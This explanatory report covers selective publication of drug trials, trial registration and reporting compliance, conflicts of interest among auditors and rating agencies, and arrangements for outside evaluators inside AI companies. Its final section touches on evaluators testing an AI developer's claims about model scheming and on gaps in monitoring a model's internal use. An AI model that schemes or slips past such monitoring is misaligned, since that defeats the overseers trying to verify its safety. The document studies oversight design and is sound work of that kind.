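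| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials published in articles, 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the main outcome the company originally named. Nine left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable finding.

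Turner and colleagues also calculated each drug's effect size, which is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, divided by a measure of how much patients vary. Across all 12 drugs, the effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32 per cent higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was between 11 and 69 per cent higher.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the team combined all of that drug's trials, as Psychiatric News points out, so the FDA's approvals were defensible. But the journals misled doctors about how well the drugs worked, which matters when a doctor weighs a drug against its side effects or against another treatment. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or editors had rejected them, though the effect on readers is the same either way.

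### Why a list of trials changes what a result means

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, had named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *In the Literature* (2009) describes his worst case, in which journals publish only the 5 per cent of trials that find an effect by chance, while the other 95 per cent stay in researchers' drawers.

Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work in any one trial, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The chance that it fails in all of ten independent trials is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the company has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one positive trial to publish. Requiring two positive trials, as the FDA usually has, reduces the chance to about 9 per cent, but a regulator still needs to see the other eight trials to know how the company got the two positive ones.

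The Bayesian calculation used earlier for safety reports shows how much the hidden trials matter. Suppose that an effective drug succeeds in 80 per cent of its trials, and that a doctor starts out 50 per cent confident that a particular drug works.

| What happened | Chance if the drug is useless | Chance if it works | Justified confidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran one trial, and it was positive | 5% | 80% | 94% |
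| The company ran ten trials and published one of the positive ones | 40% | Almost 100% | 71% |
| The company ran ten trials and reported them all, and one was positive | 32% | 0.0004% | Almost 0% |

A doctor who reads about a single positive trial can't tell which row applies. A company that hides nine other trials can, without falsifying anything, leave the doctor 94 per cent confident in a drug that the full evidence shows is almost certainly useless.

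A company can get the same result from one trial by measuring many outcomes and reporting the best. In its internal report on Study 329, GSK made comparisons on 28 variables. If these had been independent, a useless drug would have had a 76 per cent chance of appearing to work on at least one. The real chance was lower, because a patient who improves on one measure of depression usually improves on others, but still well above 5 per cent.

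Registration addresses both problems. Before a trial begins, the researchers enter it in a public database and name its main outcome. If no results appear, outsiders know they are missing, and if the published article features a different outcome, outsiders can see the change. A company with a bad result can therefore no longer pass as one with nothing to report, as it can in Ronald Dye's model. But registration doesn't reveal the missing results, and someone still has to compare the register with the journals.

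### Five ways of opening the evidence

Regulators long had access that doctors lacked. The FDA receives the protocol before a trial starts and the raw data afterwards, and its statisticians repeat the company's analysis. But doctors would have struggled to consult that work. Turner's team got the FDA's reviews of the eight older antidepressants from colleagues who had obtained paper copies through freedom of information requests.

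In September 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a new trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule took effect in July 2005. A company that wants doctors to prescribe its drug needs those journals, so the editors could impose the rule without legislation. The rate of registration rose by 73 per cent within five months in 2005, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They add that many journals that claim to follow the rule still publish trials that researchers registered late or never.

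In 2007 the US Congress required sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest stage of testing, and to post a summary of the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of finishing. Sponsors must do this even if no journal accepts the trial, so they can't blame editors for a missing result. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law doesn't cover many studies, including the first small trials of new drugs and most studies of behavioural treatments.

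European regulators released fuller documents, called clinical study reports. A company writes one for each trial, and it often runs to thousands of pages, with the protocol and detailed results. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked the European Medicines Agency for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs, and the agency refused because it considered them commercially confidential. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman and won, and from 2010 the agency released such reports on request. Two drug companies sued to stop it in 2013 but later dropped their cases. In October 2016 the agency began publishing reports on new drugs without waiting for a request. Companies proposed redactions before publication, and the agency decided which to accept. It suspended most of this work in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it only in 2023.

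Independent researchers can also reanalyse a company's data. Medtronic makes Infuse, a bone-growth protein. In 2011 spine surgeons noticed that company-sponsored articles reported no complications from Infuse in 780 patients, although FDA documents showed many. Medtronic then gave Yale University its complete data on the product and $2.5 million to organise a review. Yale chose two outside teams, from the University of York in Britain and Oregon Health & Science University, to work separately.

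Both teams published in June 2013. They found that patients given Infuse did about as well as those given an ordinary bone graft, with little or no noticeable difference in pain. The agreement between the two teams made this finding more credible. The Oregon team also concluded that the early articles had misrepresented both the benefits and the harms. Neither team could determine whether the product raised the risk of cancer, because too few patients had developed it.

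The review of oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, took much longer because the manufacturer, Roche, did not volunteer its trial data. Governments had built large stockpiles of the drug for an influenza pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had supported that belief in 2006. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane had relied on an article summarising ten Roche trials, only two of which had been published in full. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the data but did not get complete reports for more than three years.

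Their new review, in April 2014, covered 20 trials of oseltamivir. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but the reviewers found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. It also made some patients vomit. Roche rejected their conclusions. In 2015 other researchers, with a grant from Roche, reanalysed individual patients' data and found that the drug reduced both chest complications and hospital admissions among people who really had influenza. Access to the data did not produce agreement, but outsiders could now see that the two groups disagreed about which patients to count and how reliable the diagnoses of pneumonia were.

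### Whether published results became more reliable

Large American heart trials found benefits much less often after researchers had to name their main outcome publicly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 drug and supplement trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

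Kaplan and Irvin tested some rival explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Drug companies had helped to fund or supply nearly all the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. Most suggestively, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have looked like successes.

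Still, the study can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Heart patients were already receiving better treatment by then, so a new drug had less room to help, and companies were developing fewer effective heart drugs. Registration also can't have shaped most of the later trials from the start, because 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Their researchers must have registered them after planning had begun, in several cases years after, though they may still have committed themselves before seeing the results.

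Turner and a new team repeated the 2008 comparison on four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared as unsuccessful, six were never published, and one article combined the remaining two to report a positive result. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11 per cent of the older trials, by the new team's slightly different count, to 47 per cent of the newer ones. The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

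The numbers are small, and the improvement was uneven. Companies published every trial of the two newest drugs accurately, but five unsuccessful trials of a third drug, vilazodone, never appeared in a journal. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably helped, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have changed companies' behaviour anyway. Their study also stops at 2013 and covers only whether the drugs worked, so it doesn't show whether companies report harms better.

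Journals may still misreport trial results despite the rules. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kennedy claimed in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the FDA had judged an important trial of Auvelity, an antidepressant it approved in 2022, to be negative, while a leading psychiatric journal published it as clearly positive. This is one critic's interpretation, based on what he says were more than 200 hours of reading. He could make the case only because the FDA's review was available to compare with the article.

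### Who obeys the reporting rules

A register makes unpublished trial results public only if sponsors post them. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of them. Late results brought the total to 64 per cent, according to InSight+, so more than a third of the trials had no posted results. DeVito and colleagues found that compliance was not improving and blamed a lack of enforcement.

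Universities, hospitals and public bodies broke the rules far more often than drug companies did, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today (2020). In Europe, *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) identified 7,274 trials with results due under European rules. Sponsors had reported results for about half of them, with a rate of 68 per cent for companies and 11 per cent for everyone else. Companies have more to gain from hiding results, but they also have staff whose job is to follow regulations, and more to lose if they displease a regulator.

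Some of the missing results were available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted results on the register for only 46 per cent, but 81 per cent had reported them somewhere, usually in a journal, within five years. A missing entry on the register is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears. But a journal article is no substitute for an entry, because researchers can choose which outcome to feature in the article.

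The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for breaking the American law, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that uncollected fines exceeded $5 billion by 2022. On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results, and asked them to comply voluntarily. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, complained that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", according to MedTech Intelligence.

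The FDA, the regulator responsible for trial transparency, reported that 29.6 per cent of the trials it examined had no results. The share was 36 per cent in 2020, but the two figures may not be comparable because, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, the agency didn't disclose which years the 29.6 per cent figure covers.

### What happened to public trust

The published evidence about medicines became more reliable after 2005, though far from completely reliable, while public opinion of drug companies worsened. In Harris polls, the share of Americans who thought drug companies did a good job of serving their customers fell from about 80 per cent in 1997 to about 44 per cent in 2004, a decline that began well before Merck withdrew Vioxx. Gallup asks a different question, whether people have a positive view of the industry. Only 27 per cent did in 2019, when drug companies ranked last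 of the 25 industries Gallup listed, and 18 per cent did in 2023.

This doesn't mean openness made people trust the industry less. Most Americans have probably never looked at a trial register, and they have other reasons to dislike drug companies. In a 2019 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, about eight in ten said prescription drugs cost too much. The opioid crisis also brought years of news about companies that had promoted addictive painkillers. Without the new rules, opinion might have fallen further.

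The industry's rating recovered briefly, to 34 per cent in 2020, while companies were racing to develop Covid-19 vaccines. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in February 2020 a US federal court extended the reporting law to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. The hope of a vaccine is a more plausible reason for the recovery, since few people outside medicine are likely to have heard of the ruling.

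Trust in the regulator did not follow the quality of the evidence either. In a 2004 Harris poll, 56 per cent of Americans said the FDA was doing a good job of ensuring that new drugs were safe and effective. Only 36 per cent said so two years later, after the withdrawal of Vioxx, although the journals' registration rule had taken effect in between. KFF found that the share who trusted the FDA's health recommendations at least a fair amount fell from 65 per cent in June 2023 to 53 per cent in January 2025. By then health agencies had become a partisan issue, and polls on the FDA as a whole cannot show what people think of its drug reviews in particular.

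In a 2019 Pew survey, 57 per cent of Americans said they would trust a scientific finding more if the researchers had made their data public, and 52 per cent if an independent committee had reviewed it. But people who say they value openness may not notice it in practice. In September 2020 Moderna and Pfizer published the full protocols of their Covid-19 vaccine trials to reassure a doubtful public, which drug companies had rarely done while a trial was still running. The share of Americans who told Pew they would take a vaccine rose from 51 per cent that month to 60 per cent in late November. Between the two surveys, both companies announced that their vaccines were more than 90 per cent effective, which probably impressed far more people than the protocols did.

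## Can a reviewer chosen and paid by the developer be independent?

Medtronic paid for the review of its own bone-growth protein, but Yale chose the two teams that did the work. AI developers, by contrast, usually pick their own reviewers, negotiate the terms and often pay the bill, an arrangement called "auditee pays". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois will keep this arrangement when its compulsory audits begin in 2028.

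### How dependence biases a review

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks. It might choose an easier test, accept a doubtful explanation or soften a sentence in the report. Let G be what the reviewer gains from an undeserved pass, mostly future business with the same client. Let L be what it would lose if people found out, and p the chance that they do. Leniency pays when:

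G > p × L

Suppose a reviewer expects $2 million in profit from keeping a client and would lose $20 million if it were caught approving a false safety claim. It has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. For AI safety claims that chance may be low, because a dangerous model may go years without causing an accident.

Future fees are only one source of G. The reviewer may also sell the developer other services, or its staff may hope to work for the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that reviewers who used to work for AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

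Shareholdings seem to have influenced Moody's, one of the agencies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable grades than its rival Standard & Poor's did to companies in which these investors held important stakes. The difference was greater for larger or longer-held stakes, and better information at Moody's did not explain it.

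A reviewer that charges nothing can still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, and it has little to review without that access. If a harsh report might end the access, G is large even without a fee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what happens when the audited company pays the auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants had needed a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports and could not audit a plant more than three years in a row. But the plants hired and paid them. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

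Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one for comparison. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
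- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. So even if every plant within the limit had passed its audit, only 44 per cent of the passes would have been correct.

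The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end false reporting, as the table shows.

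Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports mainly affected the dirtiest plants because the regulator rarely threatened serious penalties for small violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases when they exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent when they exceeded it by less than half.

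### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one.

Two non-randomised comparisons give weaker evidence that checking accuracy mattered as well as changing who paid. Auditors in the new system reported much more pollution at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Under the old system, auditors had no warning of re-checks, but those who had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate.

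The parts probably also depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a central pool won't stop it from choosing a lenient one. If nobody checks the readings, a randomly assigned auditor can still invent them and take the fee, or accept a bribe.

In 2015 Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence the assignments, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. The experiment did not test random assignment with plants paying, though this arrangement is the cheapest for the state and the easiest to copy.

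The new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, according to a tentative estimate that leaves out some of the cost of cutting pollution. An AI regulator could copy only part of the system. A second team could rerun a sample of a developer's tests, much as the engineers measured the same chimney again. But no instrument measures whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, so if two honest reviewers disagreed, nobody could tell which of them deserved the bonus.

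### When Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers

Credit ratings allow a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. Investors paid for S&P's ratings until July 1974, when S&P began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

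Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's had already changed its fees, so a general improvement in the economy should have raised both agencies' ratings and left the gap unchanged. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which saved the borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

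More generous ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once borrowers paid them. It attributes this to paying clients sharing more confidential information with the agency. On this view, S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it had too little information. Both studies link borrowers' payments to higher ratings, but they disagree about whether those ratings were mistakes.

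The disagreement matters for AI because developers also control access to confidential information. A reviewer with no commercial tie to a developer might be impartial but see less of that information than a reviewer the developer hired.

Simple corporate bonds of the 1970s were also a favourable case for the agencies, because a default would expose a bad rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies rated complicated bundles of mortgages and other debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a study which found that one agency's internal monitoring staff judged such bundles more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes the critics' view that payment by borrowers distorts ratings when neither reputation nor fear of penalties deters the agencies.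 AI safety claims look more like the mortgage bundles, because the products are hard to understand, a few large clients provide most of the business and a bad verdict may take years to be discovered.

### Company auditors after Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year.

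A large, respected reviewer can still give a biased verdict if the people who write it have more to gain from the client than their employer does. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain from a biased audit. Its concern for its reputation should have protected investors, but the partner who led the Enron audit had built his position on that client.

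The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors but made independent directors responsible for hiring them. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner to hand over to someone else after five years. Anyone who had worked on a company's audit had to wait a year before taking a top finance job there. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but it did not.

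The Act also created the oversight board that inspects auditors' work. Inspections reached different auditors and companies at different times, which let Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett study them separately from the Act's other changes. They reported in 2020 that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news after its auditor came under the new oversight. This is unusually direct evidence about credibility, because investors were risking money on whether to believe the figures.

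Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some from countries that barred American inspectors. In 2016 he reported that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that barred inspectors may have differed in other ways, which makes the finding less certain. In both studies, though, the companies kept paying their auditors, so the improvement cannot have come from a change in who paid. Inspections raise p, the chance that someone discovers a false pass.

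### The finances of AI reviewers

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from Britain's AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. An earlier rule was less strict. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

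This kind of independence has drawbacks. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, because AI companies offer such high pay. Several of METR's donors give money specifically to reduce catastrophic risks, and they might find an alarming report more useful than a reassuring one. Nothing suggests that this has changed METR's findings, but a sceptic who distrusts reviews paid for by developers should consider donors' aims as well.

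METR still receives free use of the companies' models, and it needs their permission to study unreleased ones. According to Huo, it has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed several developers, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations affected the design of the exercise. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option". The offer may have persuaded nervous companies to take part, but it also protected any company that wanted to leave quietly. METR volunteered this information, which is a reason to take its reports more seriously, but the information is also good evidence that a reviewer can refuse fees and still depend on the companies it reviews.

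Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be properly paid until a better system exists. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of its evaluation. These rules do not remove an evaluator's hope of being hired again, which gave borrowers bargaining power over S&P.

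Accenture, a consulting firm, has the conflict most like Andersen's. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators with employee-like access. Huo reports that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to companies, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. If an evaluator in one part of Accenture embarrassed Anthropic, colleagues in another part could lose sales. This doesn't mean the evaluation will be poor, and Accenture can better afford to lose a client than a small nonprofit can. But Sarbanes-Oxley bars financial auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

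Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But if an assessor's owners know that a client might offer them billions, they have a great deal to gain from staying on good terms with it. Mowshowitz also thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Such work may well be useful, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to a check on OpenAI's claims.

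People also move between developers and reviewers. Miles Brundage, whose auditing proposal underlies much of this debate, led policy research at OpenAI before he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026. Such experience is hard to replace because few people outside the companies know how they train their models. Moves from reviewer to developer are more worrying, since a reviewer may go easy on a future employer. A cooling-off period, like the year that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, would delay the reward of such a job. The published part of Apollo's conflict policy does not include one. Reviewers already struggle to match AI companies' pay, and recruiting would be harder still if their staff had to wait a year before joining a developer.

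For now the main protection is disclosure. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about conflicts of interest and working conditions. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, as physicians did with company-funded drug trials, but they still don't know how much to discount it. Disclosure also doesn't strengthen the reviewer's position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Huo that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants a law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

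### The case for long relationships

Developers have a good argument for keeping the same reviewer. A reviewer who returns to a company learns how its systems work, where it keeps its records and which staff to ask. Apollo's team of six has four months inside OpenAI, and a new team would have to spend part of that time learning these things. Duflo and colleagues accept the point for financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

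Reviewers who do this work repeatedly also have reputations to protect. The Gujarat team found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in that corrupt market. In AI, where a handful of organisations do most of the reviewing, METR or Apollo could lose the trust of donors, governments and other clients all at once if they gave a false pass.

However, reputation keeps reviewers honest only to the extent that they are likely to be caught, and the rating agencies inflated mortgage ratings even though they were few and famous. Koivula and Tlaie would let a reviewer stay with one developer for a set period, then require a change. This preserves some of the expertise, and the next team may find what its predecessor missed. A reviewer that expects a successor to read its working papers also has more reason to be careful in its last year than one that expects to stay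 indefinitely.

### Other ways to choose and pay reviewers

Four alternatives would loosen the developer's hold on the reviewer in different ways.

| Arrangement | What it cures | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Fear of losing one client's fees | Influence of the industry as a whole | An independent body to run the fund |
| Insurer chooses the reviewer | Indifference to whether the verdict is right | Harm above the insured amount; findings may stay private | Liability laws that make cover worth buying |
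| Government fund | Dependence on any developer's money | Political pressure; budget cuts | Taxpayers' money |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | Dependence on access; careless work | A large pool of qualified reviewers |

Koivula and Tlaie have worked out the pooled levy in most detail. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their July 2025 estimate. A fund run by an independent nonprofit would then select and pay the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution could pay for several a year. But Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund. A voluntary contributor could also threaten to leave after a harsh report, so the levy would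 protect reviewers much better if the law required it.

Insurers have a stronger interest in accuracy because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection organisations. Boilers fail one at a time and often enough for an insurer to learn which inspectors are good. An AI catastrophe might affect many countries at once and bankrupt the insurer, and insurers have no record of past catastrophes to use in setting premiums. Insurance therefore suits smaller and more frequent harms, such as security breaches, better than the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

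A government fund would avoid commercial pressure but expose reviewers to officials who may want the industry to grow, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The fund would also have to survive changes of government. Mixed funding, such as METR's combination of donors and public contracts, gives each funder less influence.

Random assignment has the best evidence behind it, but Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If an AI regulator excluded every organisation that had commercial ties to the developer or lacked the skills, it might have only two or three left to choose from, and the developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment could still work for narrower tasks that more firms are qualified to do, such as checking whether a company followed its own testing schedule.

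Re-checks require neither a new fund nor a large pool of reviewers. The audit inspections introduced after Enron suggest that re-checks can improve reviews even when the client still pays the reviewer. Illinois could have a second reviewer repeat a randomly chosen fifth of each audit. If costs rose in proportion to the work, this would add about $200,000 to a $1 million audit.

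## Can reviewers inside AI companies see enough and publish enough?

A reviewer can check only what the company shows it and publish only what its contract allows, no matter who pays for the review. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed to loosen both limits. According to ETV Bharat, he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly and wanted outside evaluators, such as METR, to work inside the leading companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported giving evaluators employee-like access and promised that his company would match the commitment.

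The contracts were harder to agree on. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, explains that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and evidence about a model's risks. For example, knowing how much computing power Anthropic is putting into its next model would help both a rival and a reviewer who has to judge how powerful that model will be.

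On 14 October METR published its own proposals for private interviews with developers' staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, and OpenAI's agreements followed in November.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, or making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic withholds customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about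 leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers would learn that something important was missing. A company that redacts too much therefore risks a public complaint from the reviewer it invited.

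How well these terms protect METR depends on what the categories include. UA.News describes them as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, which would barely affect METR because its team mostly won't see that material. But Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive. If the categories cover those too, METR could lose much of its evidence on how fast the models are improving.

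Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, Clubic reports. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it weakens one of the advantages that Brundage and colleagues claim for outside auditors, who can find a fault at one company and look for it at another. METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, so it would otherwise be unusually well placed to do this.

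Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The examiners are there by law, and a bank can't remove them when they become inconvenient. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and Krell says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He would still rather have the arrangement than not.

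METR can partly answer this by choosing a few questions and saying which ones it did not examine. It has promised that its report will describe the scope and limits of its work. If the report left out Anthropic's protection against theft, for example, readers would then know that METR had not examined it.

Other reviewers have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
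|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only reviewer in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

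### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI divided the work among METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models. Apollo's team is as large as METR's at Anthropic but has only four months to test OpenAI's claims about scheming. Readers can interpret claims like these more easily than a general impression of the company, because each claim can turn out to be false.

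Apollo's arrangement also includes a rule on attestations, which are formal company statements confirming something a reviewer learned informally. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo reviewer over lunch that OpenAI's monitoring missed a week of a model's internal use. The engineer might be mistaken, and Apollo would have only the remark as evidence. If OpenAI confirms it formally, Apollo has a statement it can rely on, and OpenAI has made a formal claim that others may later prove false.

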